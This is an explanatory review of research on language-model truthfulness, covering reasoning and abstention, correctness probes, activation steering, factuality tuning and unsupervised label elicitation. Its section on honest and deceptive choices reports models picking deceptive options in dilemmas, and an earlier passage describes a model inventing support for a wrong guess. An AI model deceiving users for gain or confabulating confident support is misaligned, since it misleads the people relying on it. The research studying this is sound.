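Accuracy alone can't show whether reasoning makes a model more reliable, because a model can also decline to answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, counted correct, wrong and declined answers separately. These are some of their results on SimpleQA, with the last column calculated from the others:

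| Model | Reasoning | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among those answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |

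Reasoning made GPT-5 right more often and wrong less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions with reasoning, but its answers were hardly more reliable. Qwen3-8B recalled no more than without reasoning and mainly declined more often, which still helps anyone relying on its answers. Gekhman and colleagues' tests used pass@k, which doesn't distinguish a declined answer from a wrong one. If Gemini also declined questions in those tests, some of its gain there may come from answering more of them.

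Zhao and colleagues then increased the amount of reasoning in 14 models. Most showed no consistent gain in accuracy, and several gave more wrong answers. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning traces grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points. The share rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

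A model can become more confident in a wrong guess as it reasons. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented support for that year and ended up "fairly sure" of it, although it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort, but 17% of the way through at high effort. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more words in them.

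They also explain why more reasoning must stop helping at some point. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, and R the answer it finally gives after any amount of reasoning without outside information. Then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M),

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Reasoning can process what training left in the model, but it can't add to it. If the training data contained nothing about a person's birthday, the model has about a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right day however long it reasons.

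The inequality still allows reasoning to improve accuracy substantially when a model stores a fact but can't retrieve it, which Calderon and colleagues found was the case for many Wikipedia facts. A little reasoning may be enough to retrieve most of these, and further reasoning may mainly make the model more likely to settle on a guess. With a search tool, which supplies new information, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of difficult research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and roughly halved its wrong answers. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

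Sampling several separate reasoning traces and taking the most common answer reduced errors more reliably than using one long trace. With 15 traces instead of one, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by 8 points, again mostly because it declined to answer more often.

### Signals about intermediate answers

If a model could tell when it had reached the right answer, it could stop reasoning there. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign of correctness in models trained to reason about mathematics and logic. They split each trace wherever the model changed course, at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and had another model judge whether the intermediate answer in each part was correct. They then trained probes to predict that judgement from the activations at each part's last token. Some probes had an extra layer, but linear ones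 often did about as well.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on school mathematics, 0.84 on competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes trained on one kind of mathematics worked fairly well on another, but scored only 0.56 and 0.63 on the logic puzzles. The signal was weaker in an ordinary Llama model without long reasoning.

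Some of the signal was present before the model had written the intermediate answer. On the competition problems, the probe's accuracy rose from about 65% near the start of a passage to 79% at its end. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about 77%. The AUROC, which doesn't reward such guessing, also rose as the passage approached the answer.

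To see whether the model acted on the signal, Zhang and colleagues stopped its reasoning as soon as the probe estimated at least a 90% chance that an intermediate answer was correct. Accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% less. With the cutoff at 85%, it wrote 24% less and accuracy fell to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was considerably less accurate when it shortened the output by the same amount.

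The model evidently keeps reasoning after its activations indicate a correct answer. This wastes computation, but it doesn't amount to ignoring the truth in the final answer, since stopping early didn't make the answers more accurate. The extra checking may also be sensible for a model that isn't penalized for length. Researchers would have to change the signal in the activations to learn whether it influences when the model stops or which answer it keeps.

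MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a later method called ReProbe that also judges reasoning from a model's internal states, on the principle that a more confident model is more likely to be right. The gpt-oss-20b example is a reason for caution, because the model's stated confidence grew as it defended a wrong answer. Its activations may not have shown the same rise in confidence, but no one checked them.

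Long reasoning traces can also make errors harder to detect. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared probes on the same Qwen3-8B answers to TruthfulQA, with and without the trace before them. In some layers, the probes did worse with the trace, perhaps because its style and wording obscured the information about the answer. To address this, they slightly disturbed the activations at the end of the trace and checked whether the answer changed. Wrong answers tended to be less stable, and training a detector on this difference improved detection.

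### Honest and deceptive choices

In *Thinking to Recall*, the model had no reason to answer falsely. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) studied choices in which being honest means giving something up. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis. You can correct the manager and lose a raise, or accept the praise and say nothing. The researchers varied the raise from $1,000 to $100,000.

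One study compared the choices that Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models made in dilemmas with and without reasoning first. Without reasoning, the choice was read from the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly after the dilemma. With reasoning, the model wrote out its thinking before choosing, in some cases for a set length of up to 64 sentences. Without reasoning, models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, though less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made honest choices more likely, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. People seem to differ, since earlier experiments found them more honest under time pressure.

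The arguments in the traces may not explain the change. Yuan and colleagues took equal numbers of Gemma traces that ended in honest and deceptive choices, cut each one before it revealed the choice, and had Gemini 3 Flash predict the ending. Gemini identified about 97% of the honest endings but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. The researchers describe the second figure as no better than chance, but a rater that ignored the traces and predicted honesty 97% of the time would identify only 3% of the deceptive endings. When Gemini predicted deception, it was right about 95% of the time. So about half of the deceptive choices followed reasoning that was recognisable as leading to deception, and the other half followed traces that looked like those before an honest choice.

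Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new trace or adding noise to the activations reversed deceptive choices far more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues infer that honest choices occupy a larger and more stable region of activation space, and that a model therefore tends to move into that region as it reasons.

Part of this asymmetry would arise without any such region. If a disturbance made the model choose again, with an 80% chance of honesty each time, it would reverse 80% of deceptive choices and 20% of honest ones. Some of the other evidence avoids this problem. In a sample with equal numbers of changes in each direction, the model stayed with an honest choice for more consecutive sentences than with a deceptive one. When the researchers blended the activations from pairs of Gemma-3-12B traces with the same choice, about 16% of the deceptive pairs lost that choice at some point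 in the blend, and none of the honest pairs did. For Qwen-3-4B, neither kind lost it unless the researchers added noise.

Reasoning may also correct a bias in how models choose, something like a badly placed threshold. Models tended to choose the last option, and reasoning reduced this tendency, mostly when that option was deceptive. But reasoning increased honesty whichever option came last, so reducing this bias can't explain the whole effect.

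These dilemmas measure which action a model recommends. They don't test whether it reports its own factual beliefs, because the story about the manager contains no fact that the model could know and misstate. A model could recommend owning up to the manager and still agree with a user's false claim. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's recommendation may not match what it would do under pressure.

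### Storing, computing and using the truth

Reasoning changes what the model computes from its stored facts for a particular question, but it can't change which facts the weights store. The filler experiment shows the change in computation most directly, because the added text contained no information. Reasoning makes the final answer true more often when the model stores the relevant fact, but it can make a false answer more likely when the model doesn't.

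Researchers don't yet know whether reasoning makes a model use a truth signal it already had or helps it compute a new one. Before reasoning, the activations may contain no sign of the correct answer, or they may already favour it, as the probes in the earlier *Inside-Out* study did for some questions. Pass@k rises in both cases, but researchers could distinguish them by having a probe rank the candidate answers before and after the reasoning trace. If the ranking improves, reasoning has added to the signal. If the probe already ranked the correct answer first and only the model's output changes, reasoning has made the model use the signal it already had.

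## Adding a truth direction while the model generates

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it generates text, whereas prompts and reasoning traces change the activations through the text the model reads. Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2 to find out whether its verdicts depended on a truth direction. Other researchers have used steering to try to make a model's own answers more truthful.

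### From labelled answers to a push

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed an early version of the method on LLaMA-7B. It has four steps.

1. They paired every TruthfulQA question with each of its listed true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and recorded the activations at the last token of each pair.
2. They trained a separate probe on every attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Many of these probes did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3% of the time.
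3. They chose the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each one they calculated the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.
4. While the model wrote an answer, they added a multiple of this direction to the output of each chosen head, at every token.

The new output of a chosen head is

x′ = x + α σ θ,

where x is its usual output and θ is the direction, scaled to length 1. σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, which fits the push to how much that head normally varies. α sets the strength of the push in standard deviations, and K sets how much of the model changes. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15, which moves each of those heads far outside its normal range.

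The added vector is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any particular answer. It can't tell a model which company makes the Volvo B58. Any improvement has to come from information the model already has. (Because the vector never changes, a developer can also build it into the weights.)

### Results from 2023

"I have no comment" counts as a true answer on TruthfulQA, so a model can score well by saying nothing. Li and colleagues therefore also multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. These are their results for LLaMA-7B when each method could use 5% of the questions:

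| Method | True | True × informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Examples and steering | 53.5% | 51.4% |

Steering made answers true about as often as examples in the prompt did, but it made them less informative. The gain was larger for Alpaca, whose combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% in a test that used more of the questions. Steering changed what LLaMA-7B wrote much more than how it ranked the listed answers. The share of questions for which it gave a true answer the highest probability rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

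The direction helped somewhat outside TruthfulQA. Without further fitting, it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering*, applied the approach to many concepts, including honesty. Besides a fixed direction, they used a "contrast vector", which they computed afresh for each input by running it with two opposite prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. This worked considerably better than a fixed direction but takes more computation. They also tried removing a direction instead of adding it:

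x′ = x − (x·v / ‖v‖²) v,

which leaves the activations with no component along v.

Zou and colleagues' best-known comparison on TruthfulQA tests two ways of choosing among listed answers, without steering the model. Picking the answer with the highest probability was right 32.3% of the time, averaged over three LLaMA-2 chat models, while picking the one that scored highest along a truth direction was right 57 to 61% of the time. They also reported record scores from steering, but warned that a direction good for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it.

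### Why a good probe can steer badly

Suppose the later layers respond to the activations h through a score r·h, where r is the direction they read. Adding a push of size a along a direction w changes this score by

a (r·w).

Pushing along w does nothing if w is at right angles to r, even if a probe along w separates true from false perfectly. Many different directions can separate the same two classes. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, three standard methods each found a direction that separated the two classes cleanly, but the average cosine similarities between these directions were only 0.02 to 0.30.

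An invented example with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus noise that depends on the topic. The second number is that noise. A true statement with noise 0 gives (1, 0), and a false one with noise 3 gives (2, 3). The first number is higher for the false statement, but subtracting the second from the first always gives +1 for true and −1 for false. The best probe therefore has the direction (1, −1), while the average difference between true and false statements has the direction (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to truth, and could disrupt whatever the later layers use it for.

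Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Here μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the difference of averages, Σ describes how the activations vary together within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for shared noise, as the subtraction did in the example, while a very large λ gives the plain difference of averages.

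A direction can appear to work better only because it disturbs the model more. In Li and colleagues' tests, 45.1% of LLaMA-7B's answers were true with the difference of averages, compared with 36.3% with the probe's direction. But the difference of averages also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text over four times as much. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each push until all directions changed predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or positive sentiment), the best steering direction was still closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was.

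The best layer for steering can also differ from the best layer for probing. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied three models that process sound and images as well as text. Probes worked best anywhere from 29% to 100% of the way through the model, while steering worked best between 48% and 74%. A change in the last layers has little remaining computation to influence, but this can't fully explain the difference, because a rule based on probe accuracy and the number of remaining layers missed the best steering layer by nine layers in one model.

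Probes can still help predict whether steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the better a model's activations separate a concept, the easier that concept is to steer. This finding is a correlation and covers only steering with the difference of averages.

### Spreading the push over many layers

Instead of choosing one layer, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered all of them, with a strength that follows a bell curve:

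α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − m)² / 2s²),

where ℓ is the layer, m is the layer with the strongest push, and s is the width of the curve. In a model with 32 layers, with m = 16 and s = 4, layer 16 gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%. Each layer has its own direction, calculated from pairs of prompts designed to produce honest and dishonest behaviour.

On the honesty benchmark MASK, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 20.8 to 38.0. Three other models show how unpredictable steering a single layer can be:

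| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

The bell curve beat both alternatives in six of seven models according to the abstract, but it beat single-layer steering in only five according to the conclusion. In two models, it also beat spreading the same total strength evenly, at random, or over a block of neighbouring layers, so the gain doesn't come only from greater total strength. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported results for all of it. They tested little besides MASK, so it isn't clear what else the steering changed.

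### Passing the probe's verdict to the answer

A fixed vector pushes the model the same way on every question, including those it would have answered correctly. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) made the push depend on the question. They trained a "knowledge" probe to predict the correct option and a "prediction" probe to predict the option the model would choose. In the later layers, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles.

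Their method, KAPPA, changes the activations as little as possible while making the prediction scores equal the knowledge scores. For a single option the formula is

h′ = h + [k(h) − p(h)] u,

where k(h) and p(h) are the knowledge and prediction scores, and u is the prediction probe's direction, scaled so that adding u raises p by 1. If the knowledge score is 2 and the prediction score is −1, the method adds 3u and the prediction score becomes 2. If the scores already agree, nothing changes. These are the percentages of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B, with KAPPA applied at six layers:

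| Test | Original | Fixed vector | KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Questions that invite age stereotypes | 59.9 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| School mathematics | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

KAPPA has an advantage over a fixed vector because its knowledge probe has learned from correct answers. The probe in effect chooses an option, and KAPPA passes that choice on to the model. For multiple-choice questions, one could use the probe's choice directly, which was at least as accurate in all three tests. On knowledge tests such as MMLU, the probe was hardly better than the model, so KAPPA had little to correct.

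The method would be most useful for free writing, because a probe has no listed options to choose from. In that setting, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 41.7% to 44.2%, and lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 91.6% to 90.7%. Probes trained on one dataset mostly failed to help on others.

This poor transfer may mean that there is no single truth direction to add. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) calculated the direction from wrong to correct answers for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA. In most of the five models they tested, these directions were nearly at right angles to each other. They used the directions to choose among listed answers, without steering the models. In three small models, the direction from science questions improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points, while a direction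 from TruthfulQA improved it by 38 to 45. Some of that difference may come from the benchmark's style, since its true answers are often more cautious than its false ones. When the models wrote their own answers to trivia questions, using the science direction to choose among five of them was no better than taking the model's first choice (35.3% correct against 36.0%).

### Side effects

Strong steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The losses that Li and colleagues reported imply that steering lowered the typical probability LLaMA-7B gave to the actual next token by about 27%. For Vicuna, another chat model based on LLaMA, it fell by about half. Steering raised Vicuna's share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. As steering got stronger, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score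 eventually declined.

Declining to answer is sometimes the right response. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions, asking each one several times. When a model had given varying wrong answers, steering made it decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often. When it had kept repeating the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. So this kind of steering mainly removes errors that the model was already unsure about. It rarely produced a correct answer, even for questions the model had answered correctly in another attempt, though it isn't designed to. Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering only on questions that a probe had flagged. This protected answers that were already right, but it met their criteria in only one of three models.

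### A test on clinical messages

The most pessimistic result on steering comes from a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 400 patient messages and asked whether each described a hazard that required action. A physician wrote 200 of the messages for the study, and 132 of those described hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those described hazards. A program counted a hazard as caught if the model's reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

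Qwen2.5-7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless messages. Yet a probe on its activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried four ways to correct the misses.

- Steerling-8B is a model that passes its computations through 33,732 named medical concepts. They changed the concepts most closely related to each hazard.
- For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. They set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the hazards that Qwen had caught.
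- At layer 22 of Qwen, they added the direction from the average missed hazard to the average caught one.
- They did the same at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
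| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The figures for Steerling-8B cover only the physician-written messages. Steering at layer 23 did no better than a random direction at strength 1, but did better at strength 5. The researchers didn't test a random direction at strength 10. They conclude that the model has a gap of 53 percentage points between the knowledge encoded in it and its output, and that current methods can't reliably close this gap.

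The 53-point figure comes from subtracting the share of hazards caught (45%) from the AUROC (98.2%), which are different measures. Even a detector with a perfect AUROC could catch only 45% of hazards if its threshold were too high. Measured by accuracy, the probe was correct on 96% of the messages and Qwen's replies on 70%. The gap is still large, especially since calling every message harmless would be correct 64% of the time.

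The phrase-matching program probably accounts for part of it. Qwen often gave its advice in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't match. With a more flexible program, the share of hazards caught rose to 73%, so about half of the 79 "misses" may have been adequate replies. The hazards also included 21 privacy problems, and a sensible reply to one of those might contain none of the listed phrases.

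A badly placed threshold could explain only some of the misses. If Qwen's output had ranked the messages as well as the probe did, a threshold that allowed 40 false alarms would have caught at least 88% of the hazards. The researchers studied free-text replies and didn't measure a logit margin, so nobody knows how much of the signal reached the output scores.

The probe may also have partly detected whether a message was real or written for the study, since 132 of the 144 hazards came from the physician. Basu and colleagues didn't control for this, as they report no separate probe results for the two sources. But it can't explain most of the result. Ranking messages by source alone would give an AUROC of about 0.83. In about 30% of the hazard–harmless pairs, both messages come from the same source. Even if all of the probe's ranking errors were among those pairs, it would still have ranked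 about 94% of them correctly.

The probe's AUROC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, so much of its signal may come from individual words, such as the names of dangerous symptoms. A classifier that uses only the words of the message would be a fairer baseline than chance. *How Language Models Choose Sides* makes this kind of comparison, measuring its probe against surface features.

The steering experiments also didn't test whether Qwen could use the hazard signal, because the researchers added the difference between caught and missed hazards. That direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the one that separates hazards from harmless messages. The researchers didn't report false alarms under steering either, so the 19 corrections could have occurred because the model recommended urgent action more often in general.

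The sparse-autoencoder result is even harder to interpret. Nothing changed, even when Basu and colleagues doubled the strength or used random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the intervention, but steering at a single layer did alter replies in their other experiments. So the intervention may have been too small or may not have worked as intended.

They suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags messages for a person to review. But the real messages included only 12 hazards, too few to show how well such a monitor would work in a clinic.

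## Training on the model's own judgements of truth

A developer can also train a model to give answers closer to what it already judges true, which requires no intervention while the model runs. The training labels can come from the model itself, either from its answers to questions about a claim or from its activations as it processes the claim. Producing these labels takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

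### Factuality tuning

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used a model's confidence to train it to write more accurate biographies and medical answers. They sampled ten short biographies of each person. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and turned each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?" Llama-1-7B answered each question 20 times, and a program grouped the matching answers. A claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, and a biography's score was the average over its claims.

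This score measures how sure the model is about the subject of a claim, not whether the model agrees with the claim. If 15 of the 20 answers are "1955" and the other five are all different, the claim that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 still scores 0.75, although it contradicts the model's usual answer. A biography can therefore score well if it covers only subjects on which the model is sure.

Ten biographies form 45 pairs, and in each pair the researchers marked the one with the higher score as preferred. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

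−log σ( β [ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] ).

Here w is the preferred text, l is the other text, π is the probability the model in training gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave to it. The loss falls when w gains probability relative to l. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the starting model.

The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer. For comparison, Tian and colleagues also scored texts by checking their claims against Wikipedia.

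| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pairs scored by confidence | Pairs scored against Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 right, 12.2 wrong | 10.6 right, 2.9 wrong | 14.8 right, 3.8 wrong |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 right, 5.2 wrong | 11.3 right, 2.1 wrong | 17.1 right, 2.0 wrong |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.8 right, 6.3 wrong | 12.3 right, 6.9 wrong | 10.9 right, 4.5 wrong |
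| Llama-2, medical | 11.8 right, 6.8 wrong | 11.4 right, 4.8 wrong | 12.5 right, 3.5 wrong |

The people and illnesses in the test did not appear in the training data, so the training can't simply have taught the models facts about them. Training with confidence scores removed most of the errors from the biographies, but also some of the correct claims. The models seem mainly to have learned to leave out what they were unsure of. The paper's best-known figures, error rates 58% and 40% below those of Llama-2's chat version, come from training with the Wikipedia scores. Confidence scores reduced the error rates by about 39% and 19%. The confidence scores also weren't strictly Llama-2's own judgements, because Llama-1 supplied them for both models.

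*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) uses the same method but builds the preference pairs from the model's self-evaluation instead of repeated sampling. *FLAME* (2024) reports that tuning like Tian and colleagues' makes models worse at following instructions, because users often want long, detailed answers and a model that avoids false claims writes less. Training on preferences for both factuality and instruction following reduced the conflict. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that when an outside checker scored the pairs, the more factual answer tended to be shorter, and DPO taught the model to write much shorter answers.

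*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to avoid this by rewarding coverage as well as accuracy. Its rewards come from a checklist of facts and a separate model that scores truthfulness. Both are based on what the original model could already express, once a check had confirmed it. This avoids searching for evidence during training, but the labels don't come from the model alone because they also depend on the check.

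### Internal coherence maximisation

Factuality tuning scores one claim at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), uses a pretrained model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, to label a collection of claims as true or false. It looks for the labels with the highest value of

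U = α P − I.

P is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim, the model reads all the other claims with their labels as examples in its prompt and assigns a probability to that claim's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The term I is the number of contradictions, with each contradictory pair counted twice, once in each order. The constant α sets the balance between P and I.

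Take three claims:

1. The Nile is longer than the Thames.
2. The Thames is longer than the Nile.
3. Mount Everest is higher than Ben Nevis.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, so they need opposite labels. Four of the eight possible sets of labels might score as follows, using invented probabilities.

| Labels for claims 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of each label given the other two | P | I | U if α = 1 | U if α = 50 |
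| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, False, True | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.32 | −15.8 |
| False, True, False | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −1.53 | 0 | −1.53 | −76.6 |
| False, True, True | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | −3.51 | 0 | −3.51 | −175.3 |
| True, True, True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.15 | 2 | −2.15 | −9.7 |

The labeling "True, False, True" is correct. "False, True, False" labels every claim wrongly, but it follows a rule that the model can pick up from the examples, that "True" marks the false claims. This rule is less natural for the model, so the labels are less predictable. "False, True, True" follows no rule. "True, True, True" is the easiest to predict, because the model only has to repeat the same label, but it contains a contradiction.

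When α is 1, the correct labels score best. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50, and at that value the penalty for the contradiction would be too small to change the result in this example. They found that the penalty alone left many contradictions in the labels, so the algorithm also repairs them directly. ICM can't try every combination of labels for thousands of claims, so it searches step by step.

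1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the labelled ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
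5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking a claim that already has a label, so that early mistakes can disappear.

Suppose the random start labels claims 2 and 3 True. Given these labels, the model might also label claim 1 True. This contradicts claim 2, so the algorithm compares "True, False, True" with "False, True, True" and keeps the first. Step 4 lets the search escape poor sets of labels that no single change would improve. The algorithm has an 82% chance of accepting a fall of 2 when T is 10 and a 14% chance when T is 1.

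The researchers then used the finished labels to fine-tune the same pretrained model or as examples in its prompt. These are some of the accuracies on new items, in percent:

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
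| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

ICM's win over human labels on the two replies is less surprising given that each training label was one annotator's opinion, while the test used the majority vote of four. ICM also clearly beat human labels on the blog posts. The people the researchers recruited to judge the posts were right only 60% of the time, so training on their labels could hardly have brought out the model's ability at the task. The 80.5% in the table for the blog posts comes from training on the correct labels.

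Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

### How much the search contributes

The pretrained models did little better than guessing on the first three tasks before they saw any examples, which made the gains look large. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods close most of the gap. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53 to 93% of the difference in performance between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so this part of the gain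 can't come from identifying which answers are true. The examples show the model what the task is and what form the answer takes. Villuri and colleagues' examples had a similar role, since they mostly moved a badly placed threshold.

A stray space at the end of the prompt also caused part of the original gap. Llama models tend to predict a number after such a space, so they were less likely to continue with "True" or "False".

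A simple combination of two parts of ICM did nearly as well as correct labels. In each round, the model labels some claims, using its labels from the previous round as examples, and a program then removes contradictions. This closed 83 to 100% of the gap to correct labels when used with prompting, and 91 to 99% when used with fine-tuning.

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious weakness, because ICM's consistency check for that dataset used the correct labels. The check required answers with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. For example, "Rome", "London" and "Moscow" are all wrong answers to the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. If the model is sure that "Rome" is wrong, the check forces the other two to be labelled false as well, even if the model would have been unsure about them. Wen and colleagues found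 that ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without the check, so the use of correct labels probably explains a small part of the score.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On the two-replies task, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to 46% before the algorithm had labelled 256 items. One of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings with separate code on another model, so the method can work. But without correct labels, a user couldn't tell that accuracy had collapsed, or when to stop before it did.

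### When another idea is more salient than truth

ICM's score rewards any idea that the model can recognise from labelled examples and apply confidently to new ones, whether or not that idea is truth. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect the sun with poetic quality, and ICM did no better than guessing.

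The opposite case is more worrying, because a dataset may contain a distinction that is more salient to the model than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) built several datasets of this kind. One contained politicians' claims, labelled for factual correctness and, independently, for political side. Most methods sorted the claims by political side even when the prompt was about correctness. In another dataset, the prompt included a character's agreement with one of two solutions to a maths problem, and this also lowered accuracy. In place of ICM, the paper used repeated self-labelling, which takes less compute, together with several kinds of probe.

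Checking for contradictions does little to catch labels that track politics instead of truth. A claim and its denial usually fall on opposite political sides, so these labels can be just as consistent as ones that track truth.

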